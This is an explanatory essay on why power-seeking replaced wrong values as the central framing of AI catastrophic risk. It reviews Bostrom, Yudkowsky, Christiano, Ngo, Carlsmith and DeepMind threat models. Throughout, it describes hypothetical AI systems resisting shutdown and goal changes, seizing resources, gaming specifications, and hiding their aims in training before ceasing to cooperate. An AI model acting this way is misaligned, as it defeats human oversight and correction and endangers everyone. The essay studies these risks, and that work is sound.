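# Why power-seeking displaced wrong values as the organizing notion of AI risk

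## What are the wrong-values and power-seeking accounts of AI risk?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause global harm, up to and including human extinction. Philosophers and AI researchers have given two main accounts of how this could happen without anyone intending it. In the wrong-values account, the danger is that an AI strongly optimizes for goals that differ from human values, while in the power-seeking account, it is that an AI gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend. Writers in the 2000s and early 2010s mostly focused on values. From about 2019 to 2023, many leading statements of the case focused on power instead.

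Both accounts concern harm that comes from the AI system itself. Someone who uses an AI to help build a biological weapon poses a different danger, and Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini set such misuse aside for that reason in *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of the arguments for catastrophic risk. The two accounts also share most of their concepts, which is partly why the boundary between them is hard to draw.

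### Goals and misalignment

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work shaped much of this debate, uses tax returns to explain that an instrumental goal need not feel like an urge. People with very different aims in life all file them, because filing averts trouble that would get in the way of those aims.

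The distinction is clearer for imagined machines than for people, who often cannot say what their final goals are. John Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), notes that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) never defines "final goal". Danaher takes an agent's final goals to be those that everything else it does serves, and he reads Bostrom as supposing that an AI could have final goals that are stable and overwhelming. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that people can and should build very capable systems without such goals. If he is right, both accounts are much less applicable to advanced AI.

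Misalignment is unintended behaviour that comes from an AI system's objectives rather than from lack of skill. Bales and colleagues describe a system trained to play a boat-racing video game. Its developers rewarded it for scoring points, which seemed reasonable, but it learned to steer in circles that kept the points coming instead of winning the race. This is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its literal objective without achieving what its designers wanted. A system can also learn an unwanted goal when the rewards are fine. Another system learned to collect shields while training in a world with monsters, then kept collecting them in places without monsters, where doing so wasted effort. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the system learned a goal that fitted the training situations but led to unwanted behaviour in new ones.

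The difference between wrong values and lack of skill matters because skill improves. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines driverless trucks that crash because of errors of judgement. Over the years, engineers make the trucks smarter and crashes become rarer, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Bostrom thinks this conclusion fails past a certain point, because a misaligned system uses its extra intelligence to pursue the wrong objective.

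### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a sufficiently intelligent machine need not work out for itself what is worth wanting. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. One such agent would be an enormously intelligent AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

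Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and he leaves open whether a fully *rational* agent would reject some goals. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains except for any that fall on a future Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and a machine's power comes from excellent planning.

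Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis for this narrow kind of intelligence but deny that such intelligence would be enough to threaten humanity. They argue that a system that dangerous could also reflect on its goals and would revise an absurd one. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. Their reply makes it harder to assume that reflection would remove a bad goal, though it doesn't show that an AI would keep one.

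The thesis concerns which agents are possible, so we can't infer from it alone how likely anyone is to build a bad one. Bostrom argues separately that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is probably easier to build into a machine than a concern for human welfare. But a strange goal need not be dangerous. An AI that counted the sand on one beach and otherwise left the world alone would waste money but do no other harm.

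### Instrumental convergence

The argument therefore needs a reason to think that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal would interfere with the world. Instrumental convergence, which Bostrom developed from earlier work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. For example, money would help both an AI that only wants to prove mathematical theorems and an AI that only wants to count sand. The first could use it to hire research assistants and buy computers.

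Bostrom lists five of these shared means. The first is self-preservation, since an agent can usually do more for its goal if it continues to exist. The second is "goal-content integrity", which means keeping one's final goals unchanged, since a future version of the agent with different goals would not pursue the present ones. The other three are greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Bostrom concludes that people could predict some of a superintelligent machine's behaviour "even if we know virtually nothing about that superintelligence's final goals". Instrumental convergence is therefore the basis of a goal-agnostic argument for danger, one that does not depend on which final goal the AI has.

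Bostrom mentions several exceptions. Intelligence takes resources to run, so an agent that doesn't need more of it may prefer less. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a rock to live on and then digests part of its own brain. An agent surrounded by equally strong rivals may find that the resources are already gone, or that taking them isn't worth the fight. Critics have gone further. Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself for fear of creating a successor with different goals, and Dmitri Gallow finds that only some of the proposed means are convergent. Ben Goertzel's objection seems more serious. He argues that the goals that matter are those of the particular systems people build, which may not be typical of the "wide range" of possible goals.

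The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the conclusion. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes him asking why intelligent robots would want to depose their masters and suggesting that people who expect this are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. His reason is that goals are separate from intelligence, which is close to the orthogonality thesis, so he more or less grants one of Bostrom's two claims and uses it to argue against the danger. A defender of the other claim, instrumental convergence, can reply that robots could seek control without any taste for domination, because control is useful to them for other reasons. Still, Pinker's argument shows that a person can accept orthogonality without accepting instrumental convergence.

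### One story with two halves

The paperclip maximizer, the best-known thought experiment in the field, contains both ideas. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) describes a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". He later explains that well-meaning programmers might create such a machine by making a big mistake in designing its goal system, and that it might then start turning first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

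In the paperclip story, the AI has the wrong goal, and it also takes resources and resists being stopped. Bostrom retold the story to Kathleen Miles in an interview when *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. In that version, the AI realizes that humans might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and that human bodies contain atoms it could use. Miles, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, asked whether a limit would help, such as 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom thought it wouldn't, because the AI would then maximize the probability that it had made exactly the right number. It would still have a reason to remove people who could interrupt it, and after finishing it might build a planet-sized device to check its count. When Miles suggested giving the AI the goal of making humans happy, Bostrom described a different kind of failure,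 in which the AI puts electrodes into everyone's pleasure centres.

*Superintelligence* gives these failures separate names. "Perverse instantiation" is the electrode case, where the AI does what people asked in a way they would hate. "Infrastructure profusion" is when an AI turns most available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at human expense. Bostrom classes the paperclip AI as infrastructure profusion, but in 2003 he had presented it as the product of a mistake about goals, and both descriptions fit.

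People disagree about what went wrong in the paperclip maximizer story. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky first mentioned such a machine on a mailing list, and many readers concluded that humans had given the AI the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that the humans asked for one goal and the AI's internal processes produced another, which looks arbitrary to us. The AI's final goal is wrong in both versions.

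The two accounts differ over whether the danger comes mainly from the AI's goals or from the means it uses to reach them. One summary of *Superintelligence*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), emphasizes the goals, arguing that because the AI is so powerful, even a minor error in specifying them can end in disaster. This reading rests on value fragility, the claim that strong optimization of slightly wrong values yields a future with little or no value by the right ones. Danaher, writing in Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), emphasized the means instead, arguing that the AI would come across certain "good tricks" for reaching its goal and that those tricks are not benign. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, also emphasizes the means when it restates Omohundro's argument that even a system with harmless goals could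 do great harm through the side effects of pursuing them.

The difference between the accounts shows when an AI has only wrong values or only power. Suppose the paperclip maximizer never acquires more than a workbench and some wire. Its values are still wrong, but very little happens. Now suppose an AI has exactly the right values and takes control of the world against its designers' intentions. On the wrong-values account, this might turn out well. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal could be relied on to stay friendly, because it would have no reason to change that goal. He found this reassuring, though the same mechanism makes the paperclip maximizer hard to correct. On the power-seeking account, humans have lost control to a machine and can no longer act on any doubts about its values.

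The two accounts also suggest different work. If the risk comes mainly from wrong values, the main task is to find the right ones and instill them in the machine. Bostrom proposed in 2003 to give a superintelligence "philanthropic" values. If the risk comes mainly from power-seeking, developers could make progress without settling which values are right, by building systems that accept correction and shutdown or by limiting what those systems can access.

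### What it means for a notion to organize a field

A notion organizes a field when people sort scenarios by it, estimate its probability, test for it and write rules about it, not merely when many papers mention it.

Bales and colleagues call one of the two main arguments in their review the "Problem of Power-Seeking" and divide it into four questions: why an AI would seek power, why it might succeed, why that could be catastrophic, and why anyone would deploy such a system. They use instrumental convergence to answer the first question. They bring in orthogonality later, to answer the objection that intelligent machines would come to share human motives. Bostrom had given the two claims equal standing in 2012.

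Examples of the other three jobs are easy to find. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking. Experimenters have tested whether present-day systems show the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. Official documents usually use the term "loss of control", meaning AI systems operating outside effective human control. The notion of wrong values could in principle serve all three purposes too. A forecaster could estimate the chance that the first superintelligence has bad values, and a regulator could demand evidence about the values a system has learned. Power-seeking also need not have replaced wrong values in all four jobs at the same time.

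### The proposed explanations and how to judge them

There are five main candidates for why power-seeking moved to the centre:

- The argument from power-seeking does not depend on any particular final goal, so people can accept it without agreeing on what an AI would want.
- Mathematical results put instrumental convergence on a firmer footing.
- Language models turned out to have a good grasp of human values, which weakened the older argument.
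- Researchers can observe power-seeking in experiments more easily than they can observe wrong values.
- Power-seeking is easier to explain to the public and easier for officials to write rules about.

Any of these can explain the change only if it came first. A theorem published in 2021 cannot be the reason someone wrote a power-centred argument in 2019, unless the author knew the result before publication. Bostrom had already explained in 2012 how to predict an AI's behaviour without knowing its final goals, so anyone who credits the change to this kind of prediction also has to explain why it took years to have an effect. The best evidence would be a dated text in which an author explains why they chose one framing over the other.

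The cause of the shift also has to favour power-seeking over wrong values. Competition between AI companies, for example, gives developers a reason to deploy systems before they understand them. That could make people more worried about AI in general, but a rushed developer is as likely to get the goals wrong as to miss signs of power-seeking, so competition alone would not explain why one worry gained on the other. Progress in AI alone would not explain it either, because a more capable system can both take more power and do more damage with a bad goal. An explanation based on progress has to identify something about the newer systems that affects the two accounts differently.

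## How did the argument from wrong values work?

Supporters of the wrong-values account argue that an AI with nearly the right goals could still ruin the future. Much of their case comes from two essays by Yudkowsky, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) and *Value is Fragile* (2009). Neither essay sets the argument out in full. Yudkowsky wrote that his claim about fragility relied on about three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and that summarizing them would take more than a day. Still, the main steps fit into five premises:

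1. A superintelligence would be powerful enough to shape the future according to its goals, and people could not stop it.
2. Intelligence does not bring good goals with it.
3. Human values have many parts, and no short formula captures them all.
4. If an AI strongly optimizes for values that lack one of the important parts, the future will contain almost nothing of worth.
5. People will probably leave out or distort an important part unless they first solve a hard technical problem.

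If all five are true, building a superintelligence leads by default to a nearly worthless future. Muehlhauser and Helm, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, describe how an AI might get that much power by improving itself until humans can no longer stop it from achieving its goals. The premise about intelligence is known as the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky's two essays are mostly about the complexity and fragility of values.

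### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. This person has an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. They identify their mother with a photograph and set the device so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air and far from the building.

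The pump makes an outcome's new probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance that the pump does not reset when that outcome occurs. For example, if the pump resets 99% of the time when a fair coin comes up heads and 1% of the time when it comes up tails, the odds move from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails. The pump can therefore bring about any physically possible outcome that scores well, including ones its user or a human rescuer would never consider, such as blowing up the building.

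Adding rules doesn't help much. If the user forbids explosions, the mother may fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. The user also wants her unburned, free of trauma and still in touch with her family. They would give up the family dog to save her but would rather not, and may never have considered whether to trade a convicted murderer's life for hers. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 restatement for general readers, compares the problem to a cake recipe that has to warn the cook against squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas.

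Bostrom's examples of perverse instantiation, such as the electrodes, have the same structure. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

The pump also has a button for users who regret a wish. The pump almost always resets when someone presses the button, so nobody presses it in nearly all the futures that survive. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach it. The pump has no goals and isn't seeking power, but the bad wish has led to the death of the only person who could cancel it. An early essay about values therefore contains something close to the resistance to correction that the power-seeking account emphasizes.

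The wish is deadly when the pump optimizes strongly, but it would be fairly safe under weak optimization. One critic of the essay points out that people are rescued from burning buildings much more often than explosions throw them out, so a weak setting would normally produce a rescue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rescue is 1,000 times as likely as an explosion, and that the pump resets 99% of rescues and 1% of explosions. The odds shift by a factor of 99, so a rescue is still about ten times as likely. If the pump instead resets 99.9999% of rescues, an explosion becomes nearly 1,000 times as likely as a rescue.

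### Losing one part of value

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky turns from single wishes to the whole future. He claims that any future will "contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morality in detail. In support, he describes minds that lack only one part of human values. A mind without boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued certain feelings but not the things they are about might feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. A mind that placed no value on subjective experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although he isn't sure this last case is possible.

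He has also compared values to a phone number. Someone who dials nine of his ten digits correctly doesn't reach a person who is 90% similar to him.

One objection is that a future with alien values might be good in its own way. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could never understand. But he thinks the wish for such variety is itself a human value, so an AI without it would have no reason to create variety. Boredom is his main example. Any agent benefits from exploring its options for a while, but most possible optimizers would then repeat the best option they had found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of the particular way they evolved, and he sees no reason to expect the same of a machine.

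Yudkowsky is more cautious in this essay than people sometimes assume. He writes that more than one possible loss, but not every loss, would destroy all value. *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) quotes a broader claim, in which Yudkowsky imagines an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and says that its value would fall off rapidly as someone began to mutate it. The examples of boredom and consciousness support the cautious claim, since each involves losing a whole part of human values. They give much less support to the idea that any small change would be a disaster.

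### Why finding the right values became the main task

If the argument works, developers can't make a superintelligence safe by giving it a modest goal and a list of prohibitions. As Carlsmith (2024) describes it in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, they would instead have to identify values that lead to good outcomes under extreme optimization and make the AI optimize for exactly those values. Failing at either would be enough to ruin the future.

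The Outcome Pump suggests that nobody could write the values down rule by rule. An AI could instead learn them from people, but people's behaviour reflects their mistakes as well as their values. When someone who says they want to quit smoking lights a cigarette, the AI has to decide whether this person values smoking or is failing to act on what they value. The behaviour alone doesn't settle this, so the developers have to supply assumptions about when people are irrational. A superintelligence would also need answers to questions people disagree on, such as whether it is good to create additional happy people.

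Yudkowsky's most ambitious answer is an AI that wants what humans would want after idealized reflection, and that runs the future without accepting further human input. Carlsmith's impression is that Yudkowsky considers this too difficult to attempt. Yudkowsky also describes a corrigible AI, which accepts correction from people even though it doesn't share their values exactly. This would make the task less demanding, because people could fix mistakes in the AI's values later.

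In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that the essay is about how complex human values are, which matters because people would have to get an AI to *want* something that complex. An AI could predict what people value without caring about it. He denied that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values, though some readers had taken the essay as evidence that he did.

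### Fragility, reflection and extreme optimization

Carlsmith separates several claims that people often conflate. He defines value fragility as the claim that if two agents' values differ slightly after reflection, then by default a future that one of them optimizes very intensely will be quite low in value according to the other. "Reflection" means an idealized process that turns a person's messy desires into a consistent set of values they endorse. Carlsmith thinks this notion has serious problems, so he also offers a version of the claim that omits reflection and compares any two value systems.

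Whether people would come to agree on values through reflection is a separate question from whether value is fragile. Even if a wide range of people would agree after thinking for long enough, an AI whose values fell slightly outside that agreement could still produce a terrible future. If people would never fully agree, this might not matter much, as long as each would be fairly happy in the others' ideal futures. You should expect to dislike your neighbour's ideal future only if both are true: you would still have different values after reflection, and value is fragile.

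If slight differences in values are enough to make one agent's ideal future worthless to another, as the argument holds, then many humans are effectively paperclip maximizers from each other's point of view. Carlsmith, for example, has friends who would accept endless repetition of a blissful experience, or a life of excellent experiences inside a machine, and Yudkowsky treats both as disasters. Anyone who accepts the argument but can't believe this conclusion has to explain why the argument applies to AI systems but not to humans. The usual explanation is that humans would converge on similar values after reflection, which Carlsmith calls a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

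The closest thing Carlsmith has found to a formal argument for fragility is extremal Goodhart, a variant of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Two ways of scoring outcomes can agree closely in familiar cases, but an extreme optimizer searches far beyond those cases, where the agreement may break down. The option with the highest score on the wrong measure may then be no better, by the right measure, than an option picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to us. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, because its defenders still have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

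They also have to show that real AI systems would optimize to such extremes. The paperclip maximizer makes this easy to assume, since it has only one goal, always wants more resources and cares about the distant future as much as the present. Carlsmith thinks sophisticated agents may not be like that. An AI might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources, or it might care about how it acts as well as what happens. Researchers have also looked for ways to build systems that optimize only mildly.

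The paperclip example is also misleading because a desire for paperclips is nowhere near human values. Carlsmith suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has learned slightly odd versions of all three. It is much less clear how much optimization this AI would need before it behaved very differently from one with the correct versions.

A future with many powerful agents wouldn't necessarily be better. If each agent took a share of the universe and optimized it separately, the result might be staples and thumbtacks as well as paperclips. Carlsmith has not found a strong account of why a balance of power would help someone whose values none of the agents shared, though many people feel that it would.

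### An illustration with two values

A small calculation illustrates why the kind of error matters, though real human values are not two numbers. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between two things people value, *x* and *y*, and the true value of the result is the square root of *x* times *y*. The table shows how the AI divides the resources when it maximizes the true value and when it maximizes each of three faulty substitutes.

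| What the AI maximizes | Split (*x*, *y*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| True value, with equal weights | (50, 50) | 50 |
| Slightly wrong weights, 0.6 and 0.4 | (60, 40) | about 49 |
| Very wrong weights, 0.99 and 0.01 | (99, 1) | about 10 |
| *x* only, with *y* left out | (100, 0) | 0 |

Slightly wrong weights lose about 2% of the value, while leaving out *y* loses all of it. The loss also depends on how strongly the AI optimizes. An AI that optimizes only for *x*, but can move just 10 units away from an even split, ends up at (60, 40) and also scores about 49. If it can move 40 units, it reaches (90, 10) and scores 30.

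The result also depends on how the true value combines *x* and *y*. If it were their average, every split would score 50, and leaving out *y* would make no difference. In the original example, more *x* can't make up for having no *y*. Yudkowsky's argument requires human values to work the same way, so he chooses boredom and consciousness, whose absence other good things arguably can't make up for.

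*On the fragility of values* draws a similar distinction, concluding that values are fairly robust once fully spelled out in a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) but fragile while someone is still defining them. Later mathematical work on incomplete objectives also addresses such omissions.

### Grace's challenge

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, the researcher Katja Grace asked whether real mistakes would look more like the wrong weights or the missing *y*. She observed that in the usual examples, someone writes down a description of human values and leaves something out entirely, which she compared to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system that has learned what faces look like will have an imperfect idea of them, but its faces will usually have nostrils. She guessed that an AI that learned human values this way would also make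 less destructive errors.

Grace also thought the argument assumed a sudden takeover, after which the AI's values could never change. If AI systems gain influence gradually and people can keep modifying them, the outcome depends on whether people correct errors in the systems' values faster than the systems gain influence. Society already contains many agents that don't share broad human values, such as corporations, and restrains them imperfectly through law and social pressure. Grace added that even if some errors became permanent, the result might still be a utopia, though not the best one possible.

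The most popular reply to Grace was that nobody can say whether values are "slightly" wrong without a way to measure the distance between sets of values. Two sets that a human considers close might be far apart in an AI's internal representation, and vice versa. Even in the two-value example, the distance depends on the measure. Adjusting the weights and deleting *y* might each count as one edit to the formula, but the weight on *y* changes by 0.1 in the first case and by 0.5 in the second.

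Another participant answered that machine learning is good at finding which things are similar, even when nobody can write down the rule. He expected image systems with rich enough training data to acquire roughly the human concept of a tree. His opponent accepted this for trees but not for values, and wanted a way to verify that the AI's concept matched the human one. They ended up disagreeing about whether safety research should predict what would probably happen or provide the kind of assurance that engineers seek before they build a very large bridge.

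Some evidence supports the pessimistic side. When researchers search for an image that makes parts of a neural network respond as strongly as possible, they often get noise and meaningless patterns. A learned concept can therefore work well on ordinary images and fail under strong optimization. But these results don't show how strongly a real AI would optimize for its concept of human welfare.

A later review of the discussion argued that fragility is a measure of sensitivity, so whether values are fragile depends on which part of a situation changes and how the rest of it works. A maximizer and a mild optimizer with the same flawed values could produce very different futures. Two people could agree on how to measure the distance between values and still disagree about fragility, because one imagines a sudden takeover and the other imagines gradual change with some correction.

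These replies make it harder for Grace to assume that errors in learned values would be small in the way that matters, though they don't establish the broad claim that any small error is fatal. Another reply to her is that the errors might not be small at all. If an AI behaved well in training only to hide different goals, training would no longer push those goals towards the right ones, and the two could end up completely different.

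### From possible to default

The orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible, so the argument still needs a reason to expect bad goals. Carlsmith notes that people can point a gun at many different targets, but this doesn't mean they can't aim. He thinks the missing reason is often value fragility, stated or unstated. If only a tiny range of values leads to a good future, developers will miss that range unless they are extraordinarily precise, and bad goals become the default.

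Someone who rejects fragility can still argue that developers have so little control over an AI's values that they would fail even if a wide range of values were acceptable. Carlsmith expects many people to prefer this argument now that developers train AI systems instead of writing out the systems' goals, because it doesn't require a disputed claim about the nature of value. Both arguments are about which goals an AI would end up with, and they leave open whether it would try to take control.

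## Did power-seeking really displace wrong values, and when?

The idea of power-seeking predates 2019. Omohundro published *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind instrumental convergence, in 2008, a year after Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* and a year before his *Value is Fragile*. The ideas of power-seeking and wrong values are therefore about the same age, and the same people often held both. Bales and colleagues trace the worry about power-seeking to Omohundro, to Bostrom's work of 2012 and 2014, and to a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky himself.

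If anything changed, it was the emphasis writers gave each idea, meaning which one they started from and which they used as support. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the literature uses each set of terms, and a count would be hard to interpret. "Misalignment", for example, would belong to both sets. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that some philosophers use the word for goals that are undesirable from a human perspective, while Carlsmith uses it for behaviour. A search for "power-seeking" would also miss writers who preferred "influence-seeking". Better evidence comes from how the main texts build their arguments and what people at the time thought was changing.

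*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview from July 2020, introduces the classic arguments as thought experiments about how hard it is to state human preferences precisely, and therefore to build a machine that obeys them. It adds that very little had been written on the subject apart from *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays. Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had examined these arguments more closely than almost anyone. He was more sympathetic to some newer arguments, but he said many of them came down to "a couple of blog posts written in the past year", and he wouldn't have felt comfortable directing millions of dollars to the field on that basis. In mid-2020, then, a well-informed critic still associated the classic case with values, and little had been written to support the arguments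 that were replacing it.

### From influence to power, 2019 to 2023

The interview's reading list includes one of the newer posts, *What failure looks like*, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano published in March 2019. He rejects the usual picture of a single malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise, and describes two other scenarios.

In one story, AI makes people much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. It is easy to measure whether you have persuaded Bob to vote for Alice, but much harder to measure whether you have helped him decide if he should. Companies learn to raise profits by manipulating their customers, and police forces learn to reduce complaints by suppressing them. People correct these problems for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to follow, and human intentions gradually stop shaping society. This is a wrong-values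 story, although it involves no superintelligence and no single moment when everything goes wrong.

In the other story, an AI system learns to seek influence. Training a modern AI system amounts to searching through a huge number of possible policies, or ways of behaving, and keeping those that score well. A policy that aims at gaining influence would score well, because doing what the trainers want is a good way to be given more. Such a system would make itself useful and look harmless until people could no longer recover from a large failure, and then it would stop cooperating.

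Bostrom's AI has some final goal and works out that power would help it achieve that goal. In Christiano's story, by contrast, training can favour influence-seeking systems directly, and their other goals matter much less. Christiano (2019) didn't know how often this would happen. He was worried because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, so a system might come to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

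Christiano's post gives the two stories equal prominence, says that none of the concerns are novel, and denies that there is a clean line between a system whose imperfect target has broken down and one that was never pursuing the target. It therefore shouldn't be read as announcing that power had replaced values. His vocabulary hadn't settled either. An article in Vox took "influence" to mean skill at persuading people, and a commenter on the post had to explain that Christiano meant systems that increase their own power and numbers, by force if necessary.

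Richard Ngo went further in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's. He starts from what he calls the "second species" argument: humans control the world because of their intelligence, so if they build something more intelligent that doesn't want to obey them, they may lose that control. He writes that the fundamental concern is that AIs "will gain too much power over humans" and use it in ways people don't endorse. He takes the term "influence-seeking" from Christiano and applies it to any AI that pursues power, whether as a means to another goal or for its own sake.

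Ngo spends much of his effort asking which AIs would behave like this. He thinks instrumental convergence is dangerous only if an agent has large-scale goals and keeps pursuing them when the results become extreme. He lists six traits such an agent would need to some degree, including planning, self-awareness and sensitivity to distant or long-term effects. He also thinks a superintelligent system could be less focused on large-scale goals than humans are.

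The complexity of human values gets far less space. The conclusion of Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* says that AI goals will be misaligned by default "because our desires are complex and nuanced" and because the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Yudkowsky wrote essays about this complexity, but here it is one of two reasons for a single premise. Ngo's argument requires the AI's goals to conflict with human goals, but it doesn't require value to be fragile. Goals still matter, since he allows that a highly capable agent whose goal was to stay subordinate to humans might never seek influence.

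Carlsmith's report followed in April 2021, with "power-seeking" in its title. He calls Ngo's the existing analysis most similar to his own. He lists his focus on "power-seeking in particular (as opposed to 'misalignment' more broadly)" among the ways his approach differs from other people's. This is the clearest statement by any of these writers that the emphasis was a choice.

By late 2022, researchers were using the idea of power-seeking to classify each other's work. *Clarifying AI X-risk*, published that November by members of DeepMind's AGI safety team, sorts the best-known threat models (detailed accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe) by technical cause and by path to catastrophe. The cause is specification gaming, goal misgeneralization or both. The path is either misaligned power-seeking or interactions among systems that people depend on and can't easily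 stop.

A companion review covers ten threat models, and in eight of them the harm comes through misaligned power-seeking. Christiano's post appears twice, with his story about influence among the eight and his story about measurable goals among the other two. The team also agreed that if misaligned AI did cause a catastrophe, the most likely story would begin with a system learning an unintended goal, probably during fine-tuning on human feedback. The system would then seek power and hide its intentions, and important people would fail to respond to the warning signs.

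The eight-out-of-ten figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the team considered only popular writings in which the main source of risk is technical. Ngo, Carlsmith and Christiano are all on the list, so the review isn't independent evidence that the wider literature had moved. It does show that their framing had become standard among the people who write threat models. In all eight stories, wrong goals are still the cause and power-seeking is how they lead to disaster, since the team defines misaligned power-seeking as seeking power in unintended ways *because of* problems with the system's goals.

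One critic in the discussion below the post argued that the power-seeking step was unnecessary. Training on human feedback already rewards systems for deceiving people, the critic said, so a story about measurable goals can end in disaster with fewer assumptions. A supporter of the review replied that deception alone would only leave some number of people deceived, and that the AI would also need a larger aim, served by the deception, to threaten everyone.

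One of the post's authors, speaking only for himself, gave a more practical reason for preferring a story in which the AI deceives people deliberately. If an AI knows that it is doing something its designers didn't intend, researchers can try to extract that knowledge from it instead of working out all of human values and instilling them. He also guessed that misalignment catastrophes involving deliberate deception would outnumber those without it by about 20 to 1. His comment is about deception rather than power itself, but it is a rare case of a researcher explaining why such a story is more useful to work on than specifying human values.

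The same structure appears a year later in Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023). Hadshar divides the case into two claims, that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals and that some of those systems will seek power to achieve them. She looks for evidence on each in published work, interviews with researchers and a new database of empirical evidence.

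### The academic surveys

Philosophers moved the emphasis further than safety researchers did. In their 2024 survey, Bales and colleagues pair the Problem of Power-Seeking with the Singularity Hypothesis, the idea that human-level AI will quickly lead to systems far more capable than any human. Neither is the argument from wrong values. The two fit together, because systems that capable would be especially dangerous if they sought power.

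The wrong-values account comes up in the survey only in reply to the objection that humans design AI systems and so can make them safe. Bales and colleagues answer with King Midas and with stories about genies who grant wishes too literally, and they warn that a very capable AI whose motives differ "even slightly from ours" might behave like such a genie. This is close to value fragility, and they cite Muehlhauser and Helm for it. It was the main argument in 2012, but by 2024 it was one of several reasons why developers might fail to notice a problem before releasing a system. Bales and colleagues say they lack the space for every form of risk and concentrate on one widely discussed idea, so the survey isn't a neutral sample of the literature, but their choice of that idea is evidence of what philosophers considered central.

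Thorstad calls power-seeking "one leading ground for concern", which is slightly weaker than calling it one of two. His judgement is still useful because he rejects the argument. A critic with limited space has good reason to address the version his opponents care about most, and Thorstad chose Carlsmith's.

An example in Thorstad's paper shows how far the argument had moved from the claim that value is fragile. He imagines an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. This system is technically misaligned, but Thorstad sees no reason to worry about it. He wants defenders of the power-seeking argument to show that AI systems will be misaligned in a much stronger sense, for instance by caring far too little about whether humans lose control of their future. If value is fragile, a superintelligence that slightly overvalued green tea might be a serious problem, depending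 on how this affected its other values. Thorstad can treat small errors as harmless because the argument he is attacking doesn't rely on the claim that they are fatal.

The surveys also apply the newer label to older work. Thorstad cites *Superintelligence* as a source for the argument from power-seeking, and Bales and colleagues do much the same. At least one overview of alignment research written after Carlsmith's report puts Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's original case under "Power-Seeking AI", even though its summary begins with the difficulty of specifying complex human values. Bostrom did argue that a superintelligence would seek resources and resist interference, so the label isn't wrong. But a student who learns about his work from these texts could easily miss how much of the early discussion was about what to put in the machine's goal system.

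### What people thought was changing

Several people who followed the debate closely reported a change in 2019, but they did not describe a shift from wrong values to power-seeking. You would expect them to have noticed if that shift had happened then.

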